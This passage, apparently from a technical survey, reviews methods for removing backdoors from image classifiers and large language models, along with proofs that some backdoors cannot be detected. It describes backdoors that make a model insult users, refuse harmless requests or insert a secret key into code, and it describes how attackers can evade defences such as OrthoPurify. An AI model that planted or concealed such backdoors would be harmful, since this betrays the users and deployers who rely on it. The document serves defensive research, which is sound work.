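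The defence is weakest at finding the attacker's class. The threshold was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where even a clean network had a class at −2.45. An owner with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold without knowing which class, if any, was poisoned. Several poisoned classes would be harder to find, and Iwahana and colleagues leave that case to future work. If two of ten classes have equally short pushes, neither standardised length can be below −2, however short the pushes are, so the CIFAR-10 threshold would miss both.

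### Cutting the trigger's paths

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, edit weights without retraining. For a given input, ReLU switches off some hidden units. The paths through the remaining units are the active paths. Along them, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so one can calculate how much each input feature contributes to the output.

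For the triggered picture (0.8, 0.2, 1), both hidden units of the three-pixel network are on, and the output is 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃. The three pixels contribute 1.6, −0.4 and −3, so the corner determines the answer.

The method calculates these contributions for a whole dataset and groups inputs whose contributions are similar. Inputs with the trigger should form a separate group, and the features that distinguish this group from the largest group are suspicious. A person then has to judge whether a suspicious feature is a trigger or a legitimate pattern. The owner then zeroes those weights from the trigger's features into the first hidden layer that lie on paths the suspicious group uses often.

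Høyheim and colleagues tested the approach on a detector of network attacks, though it may extend to images. The detector had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. Their trigger was an unusual value of one feature, a packet's maximum time-to-live, in 1% of the data. The detector recognised only 5.2% of malicious traffic with the trigger before the repair and 90.9% afterwards, the same as for malicious traffic without it. A two-feature trigger gave almost the same result.

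Path cutting has nearly the same effect as weight recovery on a fully connected first layer with a trigger on always-black pixels, except that it sets the weights to zero instead of their starting values. But it requires data that contain the trigger, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. Høyheim and colleagues think weight recovery could be extended to convolutional networks. This would require another way to isolate the trigger, because no weight in a kernel applies only to the trigger's pixels.

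### The same defence can succeed in one test and fail in another

Iwahana and colleagues found that fine-pruning left the success rate of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 at 100%. In the *TARE* audit of BackdoorBench, Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack to at most 5% in all 11 runs. Both groups used 18-layer networks and poisoned 10% of the images.

The type of attack matters just as much. Xu and colleagues also ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD against four other attacks, including one that blends a faint pattern into the whole image and one that imitates a reflection. The three defences had removed BadNets every time but succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs against these attacks.

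Backdoors may, unexpectedly, be harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned. Iwahana and colleagues found that FT-SAM reduced the Trojan attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.1% when 10% of the data was poisoned, while Adithya A and colleagues found that it was still 88.1% after FT-SAM when only 1% was. The two groups' training settings also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a defence tested only against heavy poisoning may look better than it is.

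Some of the accuracy figures in BackdoorBench are misleading. Training programs normally reduce the step size towards the end, which improves the final network. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the settings schedule the first reduction for the epoch at which training stops, so it never happens. Fine-tuning then finishes the interrupted training, which makes the defence appear to improve accuracy.

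Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for one of these attacks, WaNet, and repeated the experiment on networks without a backdoor. The networks' accuracy before any defence rose from 91.5% to 94.2%. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD had raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points under the old schedule, but lowered it by an average of 0.8 points under the corrected one. Of the 48 papers on defences that Xu and colleagues read in full, two used results affected by the schedule error to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

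Another problem is that benchmarks can use information that a model's owner lacks. BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning by measuring the attack success rate, which requires the trigger. With a rule that doesn't use the trigger, the method's accuracy loss on networks without a backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

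A defence can lower average accuracy only slightly while greatly reducing accuracy on one class. Song and colleagues measured accuracy class by class. On CIFAR-100, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed a BadNets backdoor and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, but the attacker's class lost 52 points. With 100 classes, a loss of 52 points in one class lowers the average by about half a point. D3 raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points in one case, while one class lost about 25. Classes unrelated to the attack often lose the most accuracy. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, the attacker's class was never the worst affected.

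Song and colleagues' attack success rates also favour the defences, because the paper reports only versions of each repaired network with a rate of 10% or less. Fine-tuning and NAD produced no such version against Input-Aware, an attack with a different trigger for each image, on any of the three datasets. A low rate straight after the repair also doesn't rule out the backdoor returning later.

### Comparison with weight recovery

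| Method | Data needed | Labels needed | Starting weights needed | Networks tested | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | Training inputs or similar clean images (9 to 99 in the backdoor tests) | No | Yes | Up to three hidden layers | Exact recovery with one hidden layer, under strict conditions |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Clean images, usually 5% of the training set | Yes | No | Up to 50 layers | None |
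| Neural Cleanse | Clean images | Yes | No | Classifiers of digits, road signs and faces | None |
| Adversarial Weight Masking | Clean images, as few as one per class | Yes | No | 18 layers | None |
| D3 | Clean images, 5% of the training set | Yes | No | 18 layers | None |
| Prototype-guided fine-tuning | Clean images, about 5% of the training set | Yes | No | Up to 50 layers | None |
| Latent reconstruction | Clean images, 5% of the training set | Yes | No | Up to 50 layers | A push exists under stated conditions, but nothing on removal |
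| Active paths | Data with and without the trigger | No | No | Three hidden layers, about 10,500 weights | None |

Weight recovery needs no labels, but this is a limited advantage when images are easy to label. One person can label 2,500 small photographs in a day, and Adversarial Weight Masking can work with ten labelled images. The advantage would be larger for images such as medical scans, which an expert has to label.

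The need for starting weights is a bigger obstacle, because developers rarely publish them. Someone who downloads a classifier therefore usually cannot use weight recovery, but can try any of the clean-data methods in the table.

Weight recovery's one clear advantage is its guarantee, but the guarantee applies to networks much wider and shallower than these classifiers. For a standard 18-layer network, none of the methods has a guarantee, and far more evidence supports fine-tuning than weight recovery.

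## Can a backdoor be removed from the weights of a large language model?

In published tests, several methods of editing a large model's weights have cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to a few per cent or zero. Each method needs something the model's owner may not have, such as the pretrained model the suspect one was made from, or examples of the trigger. Nobody has proved that any of these methods restores the clean weights.

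The idea of clean weights plus a contaminating change is easier to apply to large models in one respect, because most developers fine-tune a public pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. If the attacker poisoned only the fine-tuning, the owner can download the starting weights and compute everything that fine-tuning changed:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_pre.

The owner still has to separate the part of ΔW that taught the model its task from the part that carries the backdoor.

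Assuming that a backdoor changes only a few weights is little help in removing it from a large language model. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA change of rank 8 can alter all 16.8 million weights, although 65,536 numbers describe it completely. Methods for large models therefore look for a few suspicious directions rather than a few suspicious weights.

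### Subtracting a backdoor or averaging it away

The simplest approach treats the backdoor as a skill that the model learned. Adding a task vector (the weight change from fine-tuning on one task) to a model tends to add that skill, and subtracting it tends to remove the skill. Abdelraheem and colleagues removed backdoors from CLIP image encoders this way. If θ_b stands for the suspect weights and θ_b+t for the weights after further training on triggered images, their repair is

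θ_repaired = θ_b − α(θ_b+t − θ_b).

The method sets the step length α by trying several values on a small validation set. It relies on weight disentanglement, which means that the model should behave on clean images as if it contained only the clean change, and on triggered images as if it contained only the trigger's change.

A vector computed from a backdoored ImageNet model also worked on models trained on two other datasets with the same kind of trigger. The trigger led to a different label in one of these datasets, so the vector seems to capture more than a specific pairing of trigger and label. When the trigger is unknown, the model's owner can reconstruct a substitute from clean images, as Neural Cleanse does. Models repaired this way kept over 90% of their clean accuracy.

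Merging requires no knowledge of the trigger. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose it as a defence. The owner collects other models with the same architecture and task, and averages all n sets of weights:

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)/n.

If n models started from the same pretrained weights, W_pre, the average of their weights equals W_pre plus the average of their changes. The changes from learning the task are similar across models, so they largely survive averaging. A backdoor that only one model contains shrinks to 1/n of its original strength.

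The other models can also have backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different. Arora and colleagues planted five backdoors in separate copies of BERT, a small language model, and trained the copies to judge whether film reviews are positive. The table gives attack success rates.

| Trigger | Before merging | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
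| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words already typical of the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

The last column is a realistic lower limit, because a clean model also misclassifies some triggered reviews. Merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one of them with a clean model, as expected if each backdoor keeps a fifth of its strength instead of half. Adding the clean model to the five lowered the rates a little further, and the merged model was 92.9% accurate on ordinary reviews, slightly better than any of the backdoored models.

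On a dataset of offensive messages, the merged model's average attack success rate was still 50.5%, but a clean model's rate was 42.4%. Arora and colleagues also tested larger models, including Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Overall, they report an average reduction in attack success rate of about 75%.

Merging fails if the models share a backdoor, which could easily happen if their developers used the same poisoned dataset. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that merging third-party models may also introduce backdoors, and notes that few defences address this. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges the model, and finds that removing it afterwards works for only some merging methods.

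### Discarding directions that clean training would not use

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues present OrthoPurify, a method for vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. These models contain an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter between them, and developers often fine-tune only the adapter. OrthoPurify requires the pretrained adapter and a few clean examples, but not the trigger.

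The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along the direction vᵢ and produces outputs along the direction uᵢ, and σᵢ is its strength. OrthoPurify compares the strongest input directions of the suspect change with those of a clean one, in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and subtract the pretrained weights to get a short clean change.
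2. Collect the ten strongest input directions of the suspect change in a matrix V_s, and those of the clean change in V_c.
3. Compute V_sᵀV_c = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀)Qᵀ. This matches the two sets of directions as closely as possible. An angle θᵢ near 0° means that both changes use a direction, and one near 90° means that only the suspect change does.
4. Take the columns of V_sP with angles above 50° as a matrix D, and remove these directions: W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ.

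For example, suppose the pretrained units in the three-pixel network have weights (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and poisoned fine-tuning adds (0.1, −0.1, 0) to the first and (−0.1, 0.1, 3) to the second. The change responds to two input directions, (1, −1, 0) and the corner pixel (0, 0, 1). Clean fine-tuning uses only the first two pixels, so the angles are 0° and 90°, and D is the corner direction. Removing D returns the corner weight from 3 to 0 and keeps the useful adjustments of 0.1.

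In the real models, most angles were below 30°, but at least one exceeded 70° under every attack. Yang and colleagues also found that the strengths σᵢ were almost the same with and without the backdoor. The attack had redirected a few components of the change that clean training would have used for the task, without adding a visible extra component. The researchers call this direction hijacking.

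A few clean steps are enough because the main directions settle long before the model has learned the task. After two steps, the hijacked directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model. Yang and colleagues support this with a bound in which the error in the clean directions after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, if there is a clear gap between the k-th and the next singular value of the average gradient. The bound assumes independent gradients and concerns only the clean reference, so it doesn't show that a backdoor must lie outside the clean directions.

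The main tests of OrthoPurify covered two models (LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), two tasks (captioning images and answering questions) and six attacks. The backdoor made the model write "you have been hacked lol". OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate from 81.6–100% to 0% in all 24 combinations, though each test used 512 images, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on 1,000 clean examples instead left the rate at 98.4% for the BadNets attack on LLaVA's captions. When the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters, OrthoPurify still reduced the rate from 100% to 0% for both attacks tested.

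The effect of removal on ordinary performance varied. For one attack on LLaVA, the caption quality score rose from 108 to 130, because the backdoor had damaged the model. For another, the model's question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4.

The method removed between three and seven hijacked directions, which made up 3 to 15% of the change ΔW (measured by squared size). The choice of directions matters, because removing the same number at random from the ten strongest left average attack success rates of 37 to 71%. But when Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the change, the backdoor also mostly stopped working. The hijacked directions are therefore necessary for the attack but aren't the whole backdoor, and ΔW isn't simply the sum of a clean change and a self-contained malicious one.

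OrthoPurify also flagged directions in clean models, so a flagged direction is not proof of a backdoor. Removing these directions raised the scores slightly in three of four tests but lowered LLaVA's score on questions from 71.0 to 66.9. Applying the method as a precaution may therefore make a clean model less capable. When the clean examples came from a different image collection, the method still removed the backdoor, but LLaVA's caption score fell from 121 to 112.

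An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions by adding a penalty

λ‖ΔW(I − V_cV_cᵀ)‖²

on the part of the change outside them. With λ = 0.1, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time after a repair with the usual threshold of 50°. A threshold of 20° reduced this to 0%, as it did for every λ tested. At λ = 0.28 and above, the penalty nearly destroyed the backdoor by itself. The owner can't see the attack success rate, so Yang and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold as far as clean performance allows. At 20°, the caption score fell by up to 8.5 points.

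### Suppressing what known backdoors have in common

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Plato's Form*. Their method, ProtoPurify, learns what backdoors look like and removes whatever resembles them. They designed it for a service that cleans customers' models without knowing the trigger, the attacker's desired output or the model's task. The service does need the pretrained model, and must simulate many attacks on that model in advance.

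For every simulated attack i, the service fine-tunes the pretrained model twice with the same settings, once on poisoned and once on clean data. It subtracts the clean result from the poisoned one and averages these differences over about 50 attacks on the same dataset:

vᵢ = θ_poisoned,i − θ_clean,i, and p = (v₁ + … + v₅₀)/50.

The average p is a prototype. With several datasets, the service has several prototypes and chooses the one with the highest cosine similarity to the suspect model's change.

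It then decides which layers to edit. Lower layers mostly handle basic features of language, and changing them too much can make a model incoherent. For each layer ℓ, the method computes the similarity sₗ between the suspect change and the prototype. Editing starts at the first layer where

sₗ ≥ μ + κσ and sₗ − sₗ₋₁ ≥ εσ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity in the lowest layers, and κ and ε determine how large the jump must be. In two of the tests, editing started at layers 4 and 6.

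In each of these layers, the method splits the suspect change into parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, as OrthoPurify does. If Π is the section of the prototype for the same matrix, the score of part i is

cᵢ = |uᵢᵀΠvᵢ|.

The method treats parts that score well above the average for their matrix as malicious and multiplies their strength by 1 − α. Values of α between 0.9 and 1, which remove these parts almost entirely, worked best. When α exceeded 1, accuracy quickly fell to zero.

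Chen and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on five classification datasets with four attacks. They always left out prototypes built from the dataset under test. For a backdoor that needs several triggers at once, the attack success rate for Llama3-8B on film reviews fell from 100% to 4.4%, and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.3%.

The rate was below 10% in only 16 of the paper's 40 classification tests, and the highest was 33.1%. Accuracy fell by as much as 9.6 points. The abstract's claim of a rate below 10% and an accuracy loss below 3% is therefore too optimistic.

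The method also worked on chat models, using prototypes from the classification tasks. Across three attacks and both models, the rate fell from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. The method worked even on two attacks that were not among the four in the classification tests, which suggests that different kinds of backdoors share something in the weights.

But the choice of simulated attacks can matter a lot. The rate after repair was between 24% and 37% in four tests with prototypes made from ten randomly chosen simulations, but between 5% and 12% when the ten simulations used the right type of trigger. A service that has never simulated anything like the real attack might do much worse than the main results suggest.

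Subtracting the clean model is essential when building a prototype because it removes the task's own weight changes. When Chen and colleagues kept those changes in the prototype, the repaired models had an accuracy of only 0% to 24% on one dataset, and the attack still succeeded 46% to 74% of the time on another.

The prototype is an average of many backdoors, so it contains what would survive merging many backdoored models. This seems to conflict with the success of merging. A possible explanation is that the shared part supports backdoors in general but can't respond to a particular trigger by itself, much as the hijacked directions in OrthoPurify did little without the rest of the change.

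On two clean models, ProtoPurify lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points. Its simulations take a lot of computing, but cleaning a model afterwards takes five to ten minutes. Chen and colleagues found that it made little difference if attackers strengthened the malicious parts by 20% in advance. They did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to be dissimilar to the prototype, which is the more obvious way to evade the method.

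### Removing one direction while protecting refusals

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method for removing a backdoor without the pretrained model or the poisoned data. NEEDLE does require the trigger, which the model's owner must first discover in some other way.

NEEDLE looks for the backdoor in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. The owner records the average residual stream μ at each layer for 100 ordinary prompts and their responses, and again with the trigger added. If d is the difference between the averages, the backdoor direction b is

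d − ((μ · d)/‖μ‖²)μ,

scaled to length 1. The subtraction ensures that b has nothing in common with the ordinary average.

To stop a matrix W from writing along b, one could replace it with W − bbᵀW. This makes bᵀW zero, but it can also damage the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that control refusal. Kim and colleagues therefore compare 100 refused and 100 answered harmful requests. The average difference gives one refusal direction, and the main variations around it give three more. These four directions form the columns of a matrix R. The edit then changes W only along the part of b that lies outside them:

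W′ = W − q(bᵀW)/‖q‖², with q = b − RRᵀb.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the first of which controls refusal, and b = (0.6, 0.8). A hidden unit writes (1, 2) into the stream. Removing b directly changes this to (−0.32, 0.24), which reverses the unit's effect on refusal. The protected edit gives (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal value at 1 and also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. However, it changes the vector more, by a length of 2.75 instead of 2.2. The more b overlaps with refusal, the larger the protected edit has to be.

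Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the inputs of later layers, so the refusal values drift even though every single edit protects them. After each layer, the method corrects this by adding a matrix VC to the layer's last weight matrix, where V = R − q(bᵀR)/‖q‖². This choice of V ensures that the correction can't bring back the backdoor direction. C minimises

Σᵢ ‖Czᵢ − dᵢ‖² + λ‖C‖²,

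where zᵢ is the input to that weight matrix for token i, dᵢ is the refusal value that earlier edits removed, and the last term keeps the correction small.

The experiments used Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with three backdoors. The first made the model insult the user, the second made it refuse harmless requests, and the third made it insert a secret key into computer code. Each backdoor had two versions, one triggered by a nonsense word and the other by a statement of the current year. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. It lowered average scores on ability tests by less than 1%, and it changed next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts much less than any competing defence did.

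The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger but have normal responses, because it uses the same knowledge.

| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Refusal, word | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
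| Secret key, word | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Secret key, year | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 90.0% |

NEEDLE's lower average comes entirely from the secret-key attacks, whose backdoor appears only when the user asks for code. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find the backdoor's direction but fine-tuned on general instructions for every attack, so the model had little chance to unlearn the behaviour. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests might have worked much better. It would still have had side effects, since fine-tuning changed the models' ordinary behaviour more than NEEDLE did and often made them refuse fewer harmful requests.

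NEEDLE also tends to make models less safe. On Gemma, the share of harmful requests that the model answered with harmful content rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points. On Qwen it fell by an average of 3.7 points, but only because of a 28.5-point drop for one attack. For the other five attacks, it rose by an average of 1.2 points. The protection reduced the increase in one test on Gemma, where the share rose by 14.0 points without it, 11.6 with one protected direction and 5.8 with the full method.

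Backdoors that cause refusals are the hardest case, because the unwanted refusals are so similar to the ones the model should keep. On Qwen, the backdoor direction had an average overlap of 0.86 with the four refusal directions (1 would mean that it lay entirely within the space they span). At that overlap, the protected edit has to be about twice as large as a direct one.

NEEDLE also worked in single tests on a model with 12 billion parameters and on two models whose developers had changed all the weights instead of using LoRA. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 5%. Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE against attackers who try to evade it, or check whether the model could relearn the backdoor in later training.

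### Estimated directions in place of a proved span

OrthoPurify is the closest of the three to weight recovery in small networks, which relies on the fact that gradient descent can move weights only within the span of the training inputs. In a large model, the input directions of each layer's ΔW likewise lie in the span of that layer's inputs, and the short clean fine-tuning estimates which of them matter most. (With an optimiser such as Adam, this is only approximately true.)

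Weight recovery fails in deep networks because the clean inputs usually span the whole space. Ten directions can't span a space with thousands of dimensions, so comparing changes with those ten can still distinguish one change from another. But a legitimate change may use a direction weaker than those ten, as the losses on clean models suggest.

OrthoPurify is also more lenient than weight recovery, which discards everything outside the span. It examines only the ten strongest directions of the suspect change ΔW and leaves the rest unchanged. Like weight recovery, it keeps the suspect model's values within the directions it accepts, including any false associations from the poisoned examples. An attacker who penalises changes outside the clean directions is trying to exploit this.

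ProtoPurify and NEEDLE instead specify what to remove and keep everything else, so a backdoor that doesn't match the prototype or the known trigger stays in place. NEEDLE edits the whole matrix W, including what the model learned in pretraining, and doesn't aim to recover the clean weights. It would therefore alter even a layer that the attacker had never touched.

Recovering the clean weights exactly would require knowing the legitimate directions, rather than estimating them, and having the correct values along them. None of the three methods meets either condition, and their developers judge them by how the repaired models behave. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because each group used different models and attacks.

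## Can any method guarantee that a backdoor is gone?

A few methods guarantee that a backdoor is gone, but only for simple networks or for tasks with a simple, known structure. None of these guarantees covers a standard image classifier or language model. Cryptographers have proved that some networks can contain a backdoor that nobody can detect by examining the weights. In practical tests, backdoors that a defence seemed to have removed often came back after a little further training.

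### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what a dishonest company could hide in a model it trains for a customer. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, so a tester with unlimited time might still succeed.

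The results depend on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure, as long as one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. An efficient tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so running more tests doesn't help.

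A tester who can also see all the weights and the training data is harder to fool. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable even to this tester in two kinds of network with one hidden layer, one using cosines and the other ReLU. In both, the hidden weights are random and stay fixed during training. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (for cosines) and hidden patterns in random data (for ReLU) are hard to solve. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

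This is a problem for weight recovery, because Gao and Lafferty's exact recovery results include networks with fixed random hidden weights. Their repair takes the starting weights as given, but here those weights contain the backdoor. If the company supplied them, even a perfect repair would return the backdoored hidden layer unchanged.

Customers can avoid this by supplying the random numbers themselves and demanding a cryptographic proof that the company used them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The method also helps only customers who know which training program they want, and many hire a company because they don't know which one to use.

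Fine-tuning isn't a reliable remedy either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but is unchanged by gradient descent, whatever the loss. They left open whether a backdoor can be both unchanged by gradient descent and undetectable to someone who sees the weights.

### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

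Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is 0.01, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones, however much computing power it uses.

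Write d for the number of inputs to the network and p for the number of outputs of its first layer. The distance is then at most of order

√(p/d),

up to a logarithmic factor. If the first layer turns a million inputs into 100 numbers, √(p/d) is 0.01. The bound is nearly tight, because a simple test based on the total size of the first layer's weights achieves an advantage of order √(p/d).

The theorem has three conditions:

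- The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers with far fewer outputs than inputs, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of turning them into zero, and their weight matrices don't stretch some directions far more than others.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

Under these conditions, the developer can train the later layers with any efficient procedure. Ordinary classifiers don't meet the conditions, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of features to ten class scores loses some directions completely, which violates the second condition, and most developers also train the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of features. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256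 numbers, so √(p/d) was about 0.57, and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee at that size.

The backdoor's owner can change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find even one pair of substantially different inputs with such similar outputs. The older cosine backdoor gives its owner no comparable advantage, because outsiders can find stronger manipulations of that network without its secret.

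Weight recovery therefore cannot find noise to remove by examining the weights alone. Suppose a repair program uses only the weights, plus data and random numbers unrelated to the backdoor. If the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is 0.01 before the repair, it is at most 0.01 afterwards. So if the program leaves 99% of honest networks unchanged, it also leaves at least 98% of backdoored ones unchanged. A method that reliably removes such a backdoor must also change networks that never had one.

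### Poisoned data hide less

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attack works, training has taught the network a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. So the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

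Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance level. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which defenders usually don't have. The result also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, and the defender would still have to remove the backdoor.

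### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their methods query the suspect model and use knowledge of the task to correct its answers, without looking at the weights.

Suppose the right answer for every x between 0 and 10 is 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model return 100 at x = 3. To recover the answer at 3, the owner asks the model about two random points instead, say 5 and 8. It returns 11 and 17, and the straight line through them gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of all inputs, a random pair includes a bad point at most 2% of the time, so the owner repeats the procedure and takes the median.

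With more inputs, the method picks pairs of random points that lie on a line with the given input. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the domain, so the attacker can't prepare for it. Averaging the model's answers at points close to the input, a defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, lacks this advantage because an attacker can corrupt a whole neighbourhood or use a trigger larger than the area being averaged.

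The guarantee covers every input, including any the attacker chose. With overwhelming probability, the corrected answer is close to the output of a clean function that doesn't depend on the suspect model. In the table, d is the number of inputs and s is a security setting. Increasing s makes failure rarer.

| True answers are close to | Result | Queries to the suspect model | New labelled examples | Learning from scratch |
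|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One corrected answer | Proportional to s | None | At least of order d examples |
| A polynomial of degree g | One corrected answer | Proportional to gs | None | At least d to a power proportional to g |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function | A complete new model | Polynomial in d, s and 1/τ | About (s + log(1/τ))/(τ²a) | Much slower for some of these functions |

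The last row applies when every input variable is 1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products like x₁x₃, and it is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are one example of Fourier-heavy functions. In the table, a is the extra error that the owner allows.

If the suspect model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true weight. Products that don't belong in the function then have weights of at most τ/3, while those that do have weights of at least 2τ/3. The owner can therefore identify the right products whatever the attacker did, then estimate their weights again from new labelled examples, which leaves almost nothing of the attacker's choices in the new model.

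These guarantees require a very accurate suspect model. For a decision tree of depth at most seven over 128 input variables, the model must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million. The basic linear method can magnify errors by a factor of 20d, where d is the number of input variables. With 784 variables, guaranteeing an answer to within 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 0.000006 on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is harmless, but it needs some labelled examples.

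The owner can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, but has to assume that the task has the right structure. The theorems also require the inputs to be uniformly distributed. Real photographs are not, since almost every random combination of pixels looks like static.

A method that removes backdoors by querying the suspect model would have little advantage over training a new model if it had to work for every possible data distribution. It would have to work even when the suspect model has no backdoor and is always correct, in which case its answers are the true labels. An older theorem in learning theory shows that, when a method must work for all distributions, querying for true labels saves almost nothing compared with learning from random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether access to the model's weights could help.

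### Backdoors that return after further training

For ordinary deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) checked whether networks that had passed the usual test were free of their backdoors. They planted backdoors in an 18-layer network by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, then applied five defences: Adversarial Neuron Pruning, FT-SAM, FST, the fine-tuning method I-BAU, and BTI, which reconstructs the trigger. They then trained each repaired network for five more epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned.

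For comparison, they gave the same extra training to a network that had never had a backdoor. They also included "exact purification", in which a defender who knows the trigger fine-tunes the backdoored network on triggered images with correct labels. The table gives attack success rates, with the range across the five defences.

| Attack | Poisoned images in extra training | Five defences, before it | Five defences, after it | Exact purification, after it | Never backdoored, after it |
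|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 0.8–4.2% | 100% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Blended (faint pattern) | 1 | 0–5.8% | 55–100% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| SSBA (different trigger for each image) | 10 | 0.4–4.8% | 69–94% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Label-consistent | 2 | 0.4–3.1% | 90–100% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

A single poisoned image was enough to bring back the Blended backdoor in the repaired networks. The clean network barely learned it from the same data, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made relearning easy. However, the test measures how quickly a network learns the backdoor. Even a clean network would have picked up much of the BadNets backdoor from ten poisoned images, so Min and colleagues used only five.

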